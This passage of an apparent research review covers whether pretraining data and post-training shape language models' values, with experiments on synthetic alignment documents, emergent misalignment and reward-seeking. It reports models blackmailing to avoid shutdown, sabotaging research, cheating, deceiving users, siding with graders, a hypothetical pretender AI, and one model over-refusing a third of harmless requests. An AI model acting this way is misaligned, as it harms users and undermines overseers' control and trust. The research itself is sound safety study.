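The commenter's figure of 10¹⁵ bits for 30 trillion tokens is a little high. At 17 bits per token, the data contain about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, and at 2.6 bits per token, their unpredictable content is about 8 × 10¹³ bits. The premise holds with either figure, because at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for facts, a network would need about 40 trillion parameters to store even the smaller amount.

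But the surplus doesn't explain why some bits are easy to learn. Thirty trillion tokens drawn at random would also exceed the network's capacity, yet none of their bits would be easier to learn than any other. Bits are easy to learn when they describe patterns that recur. A larger surplus may even make rare information harder to keep, because the same weights have to fit more data.

Much information about values recurs in pretraining text, because people praise, complain, apologize, give advice and argue about fairness on a large share of web pages. A model that couldn't tell a kindness from an insult would mispredict much of this text, so training to reduce the loss strongly favors learning common moral judgments. This doesn't require labeled data.

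The training data may contain only a handful of passages relevant to other questions about values, and those passages may contradict each other. Examples might include how a conscientious person would weigh two duties that seldom conflict, or what people would decide about a technology that doesn't exist yet. A model could learn the common judgments very well and still capture these cases only vaguely.

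How often a view appears in text also differs from how many people hold it, or whether they would still hold it after thinking it over. In the discussion of Barnett's post, one reader pointed out that participants used "human values" to mean both what people say they value when asked and something closer to what Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Text records a great deal about the first but contains only evidence from which a model would have to infer the second, so a pointer to the second might select something the model has never represented clearly.

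### Telling the target from close rivals

Even if the model represents the right concept, it will also represent similar ones, such as human approval. People approve of most answers that are good for them, so a large set of ordinary comparisons may contain almost nothing that distinguishes the two concepts.

Suppose two concepts agree in 999 cases out of 1,000, and 30% of labels are wrong. Someone who starts out undecided needs, on average, about 15 labels from cases where the concepts differ to become 99% sure which one the labels support. The choice between the concepts is only one bit, but getting those 15 labels takes about 15,000 randomly chosen cases, because labels on cases where the concepts agree don't help to distinguish them.

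Nayebi proves a similar result for agents that learn about one another by sampling. In some cases where two agents' priors differ by ν, they need at least on the order of 1/ν samples before they exchange their first message. If the difference lies in a very rare event, the number of samples can grow exponentially with the size of the state space. Because uniform coverage isn't feasible, Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety.

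Developers can do this for rivals they already suspect. To separate good answers from approved ones, they could write answers that contain a persuasive mistake and give experts plenty of time and good reference material to check them. Fifteen such cases might separate the two better than thousands of ordinary comparisons. This is harder for rivals nobody has thought of, because developers don't know which cases to write.

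The labels in these cases also have to be right, and these are the cases people are most likely to mislabel. A rater who misses the persuasive mistake will prefer the answer that contains it, and that label supports human approval over the intended concept. A second rater who misses the same mistake will add another label that favors human approval. The table's error rates don't apply here because the errors aren't independent.

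More labels can then favor the wrong concept. If raters make mistakes in 5% of comparisons and their mistakes are predictable, a model that has learned what raters approve of can predict every label. A model that has learned which answer is better has to treat the mistakes as noise, which adds H(0.05), or about 0.29 bits per label, to the description. Even if the pointer to the intended concept were 20 bits shorter than the pointer to rater approval, rater approval would give the shorter total description after about 70 labels. Training rewards better predictions of the labels, so it also pushes the model toward rater approval, although it doesn't explicitly search for the shortest description.

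*The Pointers Problem*, an essay that separates several versions of this difficulty, argues that people can't evaluate options well enough for anyone to want an AI system that simply optimizes their evaluations. The essay also argues that the choice of pointer matters because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when people optimize it. Two concepts that agree on nearly all ordinary cases may disagree completely on the cases a capable system finds when it searches for the highest scores on one of them.

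Instead of a pointer to a person's wishes, a model could also learn a fixed list of what that person currently values, such as beauty, fairness and the absence of suffering. Both would give the model the same aims until the person changed their mind, when only a model with the pointer would change its aims too. The pointer seems simpler, which might favor it, but models may learn concepts such as beauty and suffering before they form a detailed idea of a particular person's wishes. Training could then attach the model's goals to the list first and leave them there.

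### Knowing values and acting on them

A model might represent the right values and distinguish them from every alternative without acting on them. This was the main issue in the debate over the post in which Barnett asked whether GPT-4's grasp of ordinary morality should change the views of Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI.

Barnett separates three problems. The first is getting an AI system to understand human values, which he agrees MIRI never considered the hard part. The second is specifying values, or obtaining an explicit function that people can use to tell good outcomes from bad. The third is getting the system to care about that function. Understanding values isn't the same as specifying them, because a system that understands them could lie about them or stay silent.

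Barnett argues that MIRI's researchers used to regard specification as hard too. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from a burning building, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which is told to fill a cauldron and keeps going until the room floods. Barnett says that GPT-4 generally does what people mean and, when asked, judges outcomes about as well as an average person. He argues that this would make specification easier than these examples suggested, even if GPT-4 doesn't care about human values at all.

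A question such as "Would most people consider this outcome good?" takes a few hundred bits to write down, and a pretrained model answers it sensibly for a very wide range of outcomes. Nobody could write a program that short from scratch that did the same. This is evidence that a short pointer can pick out values the model learned in pretraining.

Yudkowsky replied that MIRI had never predicted that a superintelligence would fail to understand people, and that putting values into a system's preferences is a different problem from putting them into its predictions. Barnett answered that he had said the same about understanding, and that his argument was about specifying values. Soares considered choosing something worth optimizing for to be less than a fifth of the whole problem. He could accept that values had proved easier to extract from human data than expected, more like the concept of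 a diamond than like random noise, but that would not make him much more optimistic about the rest. His view was also close to an objection Barnett had anticipated, that a judge only as good as an ordinary person isn't reliable enough. Barnett thinks MIRI's earlier essays implied a lower standard.

The distinction between predictions and preferences matters for the pointer argument because pretraining corrects only predictions. If a model has the wrong idea of what people find cruel, it mispredicts text about cruelty, and training adjusts that idea. More text doesn't correct what the model tries to bring about, since a model that predicts descriptions of kindness perfectly may have no tendency to be kind. Later training has to connect the concept of kindness to the model's behavior, using example answers and rewards.

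The length of a pointer doesn't measure how hard this connection is to make. The networks that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on biographies with fixed wording held the facts in their weights but could hardly use them to answer questions. In other cases the connection is easy. The bilingual model needs only one bit to switch to French, and the connection is easy to make because the model can already write whole answers in French.

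A few bits may work as well for values as for abilities if the model can already behave like, say, an honest and considerate adviser from start to finish. They would work less well if the model can describe such an adviser accurately but behaves differently when it faces a long task with a reward at the end. The 13-parameter adapters that improved mathematical reasoning show that a very small change can bring out an ability, but not that it can bring out a motive, since a correct answer looks the same whatever the model's reason for producing it.

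Training may also produce motives that correspond to no human concept. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes the worry that AI systems will end up with strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training but lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems or unfamiliar situations. This worry is central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The essay presents the worry as serious but less alarming than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, especially for systems of intermediate capability.

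The number of bits needed also depends on how exact the match has to be. If 1,000 of the million candidate sets of values would be safe enough, picking out one of them takes 10 bits instead of 20, or about 84 ideal comparisons when 30% of labels are wrong. That much room for error might be acceptable in a system that people can still supervise and correct, but not in one powerful enough to act on its values without correction. The cases that separate the last few candidates are also the rare ones that people find hardest to label.

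## Do changes to pretraining data change a model's alignment?

A short pointer can pick out a good character only if the model already represents one, and the pointer can be shorter if the model assigns that character a high probability. Both the representation and the probability depend on the pretraining data, which developers can change. To measure the effect, researchers train models that differ only in part of their pretraining data, give them the same post-training and compare their behavior.

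Changes to pretraining data could affect a model's knowledge, its predictions about how AI systems behave, or its own dispositions. Suppose the data included thousands of news stories in which an AI system admits a mistake it could easily have hidden. A model trained on them could learn facts, such as what its developer's rules require. It could also learn to predict that an AI described in a text will admit its mistakes. Or it could develop a disposition to admit its own mistakes, even when hiding them would earn a higher reward. The model's predictions about AI systems can shape its own behavior because post-training has it write as an AI assistant.

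### Labeling and removing text

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Tomek Korbak and colleagues left undesirable text in the data but labeled it, so that small models learned to tell it apart from text people prefer. Maini and colleagues went further in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) by filtering web pages, rewriting unsafe ones as safer stories, adding examples of refusals and moral lessons, and marking harmful text with a special token.

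Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, later tested the resulting model, SafeLM, alongside their own small models. SafeLM resisted more attempts to trick it into harmful answers than their models did, but it also refused 33% of harmless requests, compared with 14–17% for theirs. When they gave SafeLM's pretrained version their own post-training, it refused 17% of harmless requests but more of the attempts to trick it succeeded, so some of SafeLM's apparent safety came from refusing too readily.

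Filtering pretraining data seems to work best for removing knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous technical subjects out of the pretraining data of open models and found that the resulting safeguards resisted tampering. This makes sense because anyone restoring the missing facts has to supply all of them again. Restoring a disposition may take only a few bits, because the model can still learn about the unwanted character from the rest of its data.

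Minder and colleagues kept one model from learning to predict any document that a classifier rated harmful, which removed about 5.5% of the tokens. In moral dilemmas, this filtered model put learning and creativity ahead of truthfulness and justice, as the unfiltered model did.

Filtering might still limit how far bad behavior spreads later. In an artificial setting described in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), researchers varied the share of misaligned examples in pretraining, trained the model to behave well, then trained it to misbehave on one narrow task. When the task was hard, the misbehavior spread more to other subjects if pretraining had included more misaligned examples. Its strength on other subjects, as a fraction of its strength on the original task, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37.

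### Adding documents about AI systems

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report the main experiment on text about AI. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, including 50 billion of mid-training. They removed most text about AI from one model's data, using a list of terms ranging from "HAL 9000" to "machine learning". For other models, they kept that text and added synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well or badly.

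They tested the models on 4,174 questions in which an AI has to choose between two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Articles and podcasts about AI safety were the source of 2,671 questions, and a textbook was the source of the other 1,503. The synthetic documents covered only the scenarios from the articles and podcasts, averaging about 2,800 documents per question for each kind of behavior. They were written as news stories, research papers, lectures and science fiction, and usually explained why the AI had rejected the other option.

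All models then had the same post-training, with SFT on about 2 million conversations and direct preference optimization. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action on the questions from the articles.

| Change to the data | Share of all tokens | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45% | 35% |
| Most text about AI removed | 9% removed | 31% | 31% |
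| Badly behaved AI, added throughout | 1% | 51% | 27% |
| Badly behaved AI, added in mid-training | 0.09% | 67% | 45% |
| Badly behaved AI, added at the very end | 0.09% | 74% | 46% |
| Well-behaved AI, added throughout | 1% | 9% | 13% |
| Well-behaved AI, added in mid-training | 0.09% | 6% | 24% |
| Well-behaved AI, added at the very end | 0.09% | 1% | 15% |

Adding 1% good examples reduced misaligned choices by 36 percentage points before post-training and 22 points afterward, while filtering out 9% of the data reduced them by 14 and 4 points. Results on the textbook questions were similar, with misaligned choices falling from 40% to 6% before post-training, so the models hadn't just memorized answers to particular scenarios.

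Models easily learn a pattern that recurs in millions of documents, so it isn't surprising that 1% of the data is enough. It is harder to explain why the model that received bad examples throughout training ended up better aligned after post-training than the unchanged model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned more clearly what bad behavior is may be easier to train out of it. But models that received bad examples only late in training remained less aligned than the unchanged model, so this explanation can't hold in general.

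The well-behaved model also got slightly worse in post-training, from 9% to 13%. Tice and colleagues think this is because their post-training data were mostly about harmful requests from users, while their documents were about AI systems that deceive people or seek power.

### What the cost and the scores mean

The models trained with good examples were somewhat less capable. Across seven benchmarks, the average score was 49% for the unchanged model, 45% for the model with good examples throughout, and 47% for the two that received them late. The largest drops were on easy science questions, from 85% to 74%, and on everyday physical reasoning, from 66% to 55%. But the model with bad examples throughout averaged 46%, so the documents' moral content probably wasn't the cause. Each version was trained only once, so Tice and colleagues can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

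The drop from 45% to 9% also needs careful interpretation. Guessing between two options would produce the misaligned action half of the time, so the unchanged model did little better than chance. The good documents may have taught the model which option a well-behaved AI would choose as much as they replaced a harmful tendency. But the bad documents raised the rate to 74%, well above chance, so the documents clearly can change which action a model predicts.

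Models that never trained on the synthetic documents can reach similar scores. Tice and colleagues gave the same questions to two public models of about the same size, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. After their own post-training, these models chose the misaligned action 17% and 15% of the time, close to the 13% of the best model with good examples throughout. The OLMo models had much better training in other respects, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the documents may add less to a stronger model.

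The questions also have obvious answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would, so the same weights can produce either score. The questions measure which character a model adopts when a prompt calls it an AI, which is closer to a representation of how AIs behave than to a disposition.

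The targeted documents also resembled the test questions. Tice and colleagues tried two collections of fiction instead, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion. These novels totaled 880 million tokens, compared with 500 million for the targeted documents, but were much less effective. Most of a novel is about other characters, plot and scenery, so it contains few examples of an AI making a difficult choice. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the targeted documents may have worked better mainly because they resembled the questions.

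### Does it help to start early?

Tice and colleagues conclude that developers can add the documents late. After post-training, models given 500 million tokens of them at the very end of training did almost as well as models given 11 times as many throughout. Developers could therefore improve an existing model without repeating its pretraining. But spreading the same 500 million tokens over mid-training left the rate at 24%, so timing had some effect that the researchers can't yet explain.

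Minder and colleagues found a much larger advantage for starting early. They pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens and inserted comments averaging 53 tokens into about 10% of the documents. The comments made up 0.55% of the data. Another language model wrote each comment in the first person, reacting to the preceding text according to a list of principles called a constitution. A special token introduced each comment, and the same token later introduced the assistant's answers.

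A second model received the same comments only at the end of pretraining. Both models learned to predict the same tokens, so the comparison isolates timing better than the one by Tice and colleagues. The model that received comments early chose the risky action in moral dilemmas 18 points less often than a model without comments, and 19 points less often than the one that received them late. Late comments didn't help on these dilemmas, but they were at least as good as early ones at preventing users from tricking the model into harmful answers.

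The benefit in the dilemmas appeared only when Minder and colleagues post-trained the model on example answers written in the same style and according to the same principles as the comments. They call this connection persona binding. In another test, they removed every post-training example that cited certain principles. The early model still cited the missing principles 21% as often as it did with the full set of examples, whereas a model without comments never cited them. At least some knowledge from pretraining therefore carried over into the assistant's answers.

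The two studies used different documents and tests, and each trained its models only once, so they don't settle when to start adding the documents. Late documents may be enough to change what a model predicts an AI will do in familiar scenarios, while early ones may have more influence on how it weighs principles against each other. Minder and colleagues inferred their models' choices from the probabilities of the two options, because models of this size often avoided the dilemma when they wrote freely. Their results are therefore limited to small models answering multiple-choice questions.

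### Results from AI companies

In March 2026, OpenAI tried the documents from the main study on a larger model, about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini (*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*). After pretraining, one version of the model trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, a second on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then had SFT and RL on mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

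On the original multiple-choice questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the main study. The differences largely disappeared when OpenAI used more realistic tests, which measured whether the models deceived users in conversation, resorted to blackmail, secretly broke rules or cheated on impossible programming tasks. In conversations, the versions with good and bad documents usually did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the version with neither. The good documents reduced blackmail, but the bad ones led to better scores on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. On tasks where the model acted by itself, the three versions' averages didn't differ significantly.

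If documents describing good and bad conduct both help, something other than the conduct must explain the benefit. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, so that it learns good behavior more easily later.

Anthropic's results are more encouraging. In January 2026, it published a constitution describing the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that the document is over 35,000 tokens long and that a user had already persuaded Claude Opus 4.5 to recite it from memory. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with documents about this constitution and stories about admirable AI systems.

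One test puts the model in a fictional company that plans to shut it down, and gives the model compromising information about an employee. Training on a large collection of documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. In another experiment, adding 30 million tokens of stories to the other documents reduced misaligned behavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories described the AI's reasons and state of mind as well as its actions, which may be why they worked better than the rewritten novels.

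Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. In their view, it treats the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research less often when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name. This supports the idea that what a model learns about how AI systems behave, largely from fiction, can influence its own behavior.

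The improvement from Anthropic's documents lasted through RL aimed at preventing harmful behavior. OpenAI's RL had no such aim, which could explain part of the disagreement. The difference may also arise because Anthropic's documents taught a specific character and the reasons for that character's principles, and Anthropic's later training reinforced the same character. This explanation is plausible because persona binding was important in the smaller models, but nobody has compared the two companies' methods on the same model.

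Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. It changed its example conversations and RL tasks at the same time, so the good behavior of those models doesn't show how much the documents contributed.

### Knowing the rules without following them

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested whether documents can give a model a particular motive when its later training fits more than one. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter that shares work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model first on 190 million tokens about AI systems that follow the charter, then on 8,192 example assignments in which both motives led to the same choice.

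When the motives later conflicted, this model followed the charter 90% of the time. A model trained instead on documents about minimizing cost chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The examples were compatible with either motive, so the documents must have determined how the models generalized from the examples.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the cheapest crew over the charter, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The 164 replacements contained less than a two-thousandth as many tokens as the documents. In conversation, the model still showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for it about as often as before.

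Documents also only partly helped models follow rules that the examples never showed. In a separate test, the examples demonstrated five of the charter's clauses and left out two. Documents about all seven raised compliance with the missing clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gain shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' demonstrations of those two clauses with general descriptions. In another invented setting, models trained first on documents about a fictional version of Python, then on examples that used half of its unusual rules. The examples made the models less likely to follow the other half.

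The next table compares the amounts of data used. Both OpenAI and Baines et al. added documents to models whose original training data they don't fully describe, so we calculated their shares of the pretraining data by assuming a total of 15 trillion tokens, as for Llama 3.

| Experiment | Added tokens | Share of all tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, throughout | 5.5 billion | 1% | Misaligned answers fell from 35% to 13% |
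| Tice and colleagues, at the end | 500 million | 0.09% | Misaligned answers fell from 35% to 15% |
| Minder and colleagues, throughout | 2.7 billion | 0.55% | Risky choices fell by 18 points |
| OpenAI | 340 million | About 0.002% | Good and bad documents had similar effects in realistic tests |
| Baines and colleagues | 190 million | About 0.001% | 90% followed the charter, or 13% after 164 contrary examples |
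| Kutasov and colleagues | Total not published | Unknown | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |

OpenAI's share is about a fortieth of the smallest dose in the main study, but the number of tokens is similar. Research on poisoned training data suggests that the number of documents can matter more than their share, so the smaller share may not explain OpenAI's weaker result. Baines and colleagues varied the amount from 1 million to 1 billion tokens across their models and found that the later examples usually mattered more. The documents' content and whether later training is consistent with it seem to matter at least as much as the dose.

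### Will it work for more capable systems?

The largest effects on values come from models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the models companies now deploy. Tice and colleagues reply that their limited computing budget let them compare many kinds of data only by using small models. Minder and colleagues report that the advantage of early comments over late ones grew from 4 to 19 points when they moved from a 1.7-billion-parameter model to a larger one trained on five times as much data. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and larger models gave weaker or more fragile results in tests by OpenAI and by Baines and colleagues.

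Tice and colleagues also concede that multiple-choice questions are a simple test, but their models were too weak for long tasks in which an AI uses tools and acts on its own. As a check, they trained the models to give harmful medical, financial or sports advice, which is known to cause misbehavior on unrelated subjects. The models then chose the misaligned action much more often, so the questions do detect a broader change in behavior. The good documents gave no protection against this training, but further training on harmless exercises did little to weaken the documents' effect.

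Some people doubt that pretraining influences a model's values much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers it a minority influence and thinks both phases of post-training matter much more. Kutasov and colleagues agree that documents can't replace good RL. They don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating.

Supporters see the documents mainly as a way to give post-training a better starting point. A capable model might acquire a bad goal early in post-training and then behave well only to prevent further training from changing it. Tice and colleagues suggest that starting closer to the intended values might make a model less likely to acquire such a goal. They haven't tested this, because their models aren't capable enough to deceive their trainers in this way.

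Documents about well-behaved AI might also fail to distinguish an honest AI from one that pretends to be honest until it is powerful enough to stop. For an ideal learner, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × P(documents | honest AI) / P(documents | pretender).

If both characters would behave identically in every document, the fraction is 1 and the odds never change. One possible answer is to include stories in which an AI has many safe chances to betray people over a long period and never does. If a pretender would betray people in 10% of such stories, 20 independent stories without a betrayal would make the honest character about eight times as likely relative to the pretender. These stories would not help rule out a pretender that waits for a situation no document describes.

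## Does post-training create dispositions or select existing ones?

Pretraining documents about well-behaved AI matter only if post-training builds on what the model learned from them. On one view it does, because a pretrained model can already play many characters and post-training makes one of them much more likely. The opposing view is that post-training, especially RL, can produce dispositions that the pretraining data never described, because they earn reward.

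| | If post-training selects | If post-training creates |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Little, because the model already represents the disposition | Enough to specify the disposition itself |
| Reversibility | A little contrary training brings back another character, and the first remains easy to recover | Once further training erases the disposition, restoring it takes about as much data as before |
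| New situations | The model behaves as the selected character would, even on subjects absent from post-training | The behavior spreads only as far as situations resemble the training tasks |

Creating a disposition and selecting an existing one are two ends of a scale. If a model behaves a certain way with probability p, making that its usual behavior takes about −log₂ p bits. Something it does once in 1,000 attempts takes about 10 bits, and something it would do once in 10³⁰ takes about 100. If describing the second behavior from scratch would also take 100 bits, pretraining has contributed nothing to it and post-training has to supply all of it.

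### How little it takes to adapt a model

The selection view became widely known as the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). They fine-tuned a Llama model on only 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and answers, without RL, and got a capable assistant. They concluded that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

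A count of examples is a crude measure, since 1,000 long answers can contain a lot of information. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures the length of a program instead. A task's complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. If C(s) is the complexity of reaching score s from scratch, and C(s | M) the complexity for a program that can use a pretrained model M, the hypothesis becomes

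C(s | M) ≪ C(s).

The experiments covered mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions, with three models. Programs of a few kilobytes were sometimes enough to make a pretrained model perform well. But when the experiments compared checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, strong performance often required a program of megabytes to gigabytes before post-training, while less than a kilobyte was enough afterwards.

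A gigabyte is 8 billion bits, about as much as an 8-billion-parameter model seems to learn from its first 160 billion tokens. If adapting a pretrained model took that much information, it would be hard to call the process selection. The short programs that work after post-training don't show that the whole adaptation was small, because the weights already contain what post-training added. But the length of any program researchers find is only an upper limit on the shortest possible length. Researchers found the 13-parameter adapters with a method designed to find tiny changes, and a less suitable method could have missed them.

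*Neural Thickets* (2026) gives another reason to expect short descriptions. It reports that models specialized in various tasks lie densely around the pretrained weights, so a developer can find them by making random changes to the weights and keeping the ones that help. If one random change in 1,000 improves performance on a task, a sender and receiver who share a list of random changes need only about 10 bits to identify one that helps.

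All of this concerns abilities. The better evidence about dispositions comes from experiments in which training changed a model's character by accident.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley, Tan and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* gives examples in which the model advised a bored user to try expired medications, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and chose Hitler as its favorite historical figure. The model's answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, so its character had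 not changed completely.

The flawed code used for fine-tuning contains no information about medicine or Hitler, so it couldn't have taught the model how to respond on each subject separately. The pretrained model must already have connected writing flawed code with malicious behavior on other subjects, presumably because people who are malicious in one way often write maliciously about other things. Fine-tuning then only has to make the malicious character more probable.

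An ideal learner would need very few examples to infer that the assistant is malicious. Suppose it starts with odds of one in a million that this is true. A malicious assistant hides a flaw in half of its answers, and a well-meaning one makes such a mistake in 5%. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds by 10, so six of them bring the odds to even. Gradient descent is much less efficient, but the same reasoning explains the result of a control experiment by Betley and colleagues. When the user asked for the same flawed code for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. A well-meaning assistant would also write flawed code for a teacher who asked for it, so the examples no longer favored the malicious character.

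The effect also occurs with traits other than malice. Astral Codex Ten describes follow-up work in which a model trained to use 19th-century names for birds began to express 19th-century opinions, such as that a woman's place is in the home.

Some researchers have looked for the malicious character inside the network. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations, and researchers can treat a character as a few directions in the space of possible activations. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular directions of length 1, then

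h′ = h − UUᵀh

removes them from the activations h and leaves everything else unchanged. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions that four unrelated kinds of harmful training share and that exist in the model before any fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, which had never trained on harmful examples, produced misaligned answers in up to 45.4% of cases, and larger additions had larger effects.

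When the researchers removed the same directions from the weight updates and left the activations alone, misalignment stayed at 26.6%. This is hard to explain if the updates caused misalignment by pushing along those directions. It therefore counts against the alternative explanation that broad misalignment is a side effect of training, in which weight changes that help with the narrow task happen to disturb other behavior. The result for the original model matters most here because it shows that the model could already produce the whole range of bad behavior.

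Less direct evidence also suggests that post-training selects existing dispositions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, but found no good example of one that taught the narrow task without the broad misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that emergent misalignment occurs in many model families and even with a single rank-1 adapter, which has little room to store a new character. It also notes that different training data can produce different kinds of misalignment, and that researchers still disagree about why narrow data have such broad effects.

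### Why fine-tuning is easy to undo

If post-training selects one character, the others should still be in the model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment in which fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. The researchers then took the direction that represented honesty in the original model and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations. Misaligned answers fell to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method, and an honesty score rose from 46.2% to between 74.6% and 79.4%, well above the original model's 56.3%. Fine-tuning hadn't erased the representation of honesty or moved it elsewhere, although adding the direction eliminated only about half of the misaligned answers.

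*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), by Ji and colleagues, explains reversibility with a compression argument. They treat a model as a compressor for everything it has trained on. Let P be the pretraining data and A the much smaller alignment data, and let γ be the compressed size of a dataset divided by its original size. When a little further training disturbs the model, the two compression rates change in inverse proportion to the sizes of the datasets:

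|Δγ_A| / |Δγ_P| ≈ |P| / |A|,

apart from constant factors. The reason is that a compressor with limited capacity has to make room for the new data somewhere. Marin's pretraining data had about 2,400 times as many tokens as its SFT data, so getting a tenth of a bit worse on every pretraining token would add 2,400 times as much to the total code length as getting a tenth of a bit worse on every SFT token. The cheapest thing to give up is the alignment data.

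Ji and colleagues call this property elasticity, by analogy with a spring. In one set of experiments, they trained models to write positive film reviews or safe answers, then trained them on small amounts of the opposite. Performance dropped quickly at first and more slowly once the models were close to their pretrained behavior. It dropped faster in models that had received more of the positive training. In another set of experiments, training a model back toward an earlier checkpoint was easier than training it forward to a later one. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

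The argument's weak point is that real fine-tuning doesn't minimize the total code length. The pretraining text is no longer present, so each update reduces the loss only on the new examples. Any pull toward the old behavior has to come from how pretraining arranged the weights, and the sizes of the datasets don't determine that arrangement. The theorem also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation. Because of the cost, they didn't test elasticity across all of pretraining and alignment.

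A spring is a poor analogy for a model. The model's weights stay where they are until someone trains it again, whereas a stretched spring returns by itself when released. "Returning to pretraining" could also mean many different dispositions, because a pretrained model can continue text by honest or dishonest people, while a spring has a single resting position.

Size alone can't determine how long a disposition lasts. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports an experiment in which OpenAI mixed a small share of realistic conversations that reward honesty, fairness and similar traits into a model's ordinary RL. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, and later harmful fine-tuning eroded these traits less than in a comparison model. Training on health conversations alone also reduced cheating and deception elsewhere, which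 looks as if training selected a generally good character.

Easy reversal is also weaker evidence for selection than it seems. Networks quickly forget newly learned facts when they train on other data, even though those facts did not come from pretraining. Reversal supports selection only if the old behavior comes back from much less data than it would take to teach it for the first time.

### Siding with the grader

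The main evidence that post-training creates dispositions concerns reward-seeking, in which a model tries to produce whatever it expects its grader to score highly. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on synthetic news articles, memos and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens, half about the grader and half about the users. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI systems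 respond to them, so the models had no behavior to imitate.

If R is the rate at which a copy uses style f, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader prefers f, users don't) − logit R(users prefer f, grader doesn't),

where logit r = ln(r/(1 − r)). A positive gap means that the model follows the grader. Describing both parties is essential. In earlier trials with only one, models inferred that whatever the described party liked, everyone else would like too.

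They checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. On three longer tests, it failed for the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader. The unmodified model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had also leaned toward the grader.

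They then applied the method to four checkpoints from an RL run that trained the capabilities of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they made 36 fine-tuned copies, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairings of four parties and two directions. The fourth party, European Union law, was a control because it should have little bearing on coding choices such as quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap favoring the grader over each of the other three parties grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints weren't just more responsive to documents in general. The growth was strong on some tests and uncertain on others, including one with realistic programming exercises.

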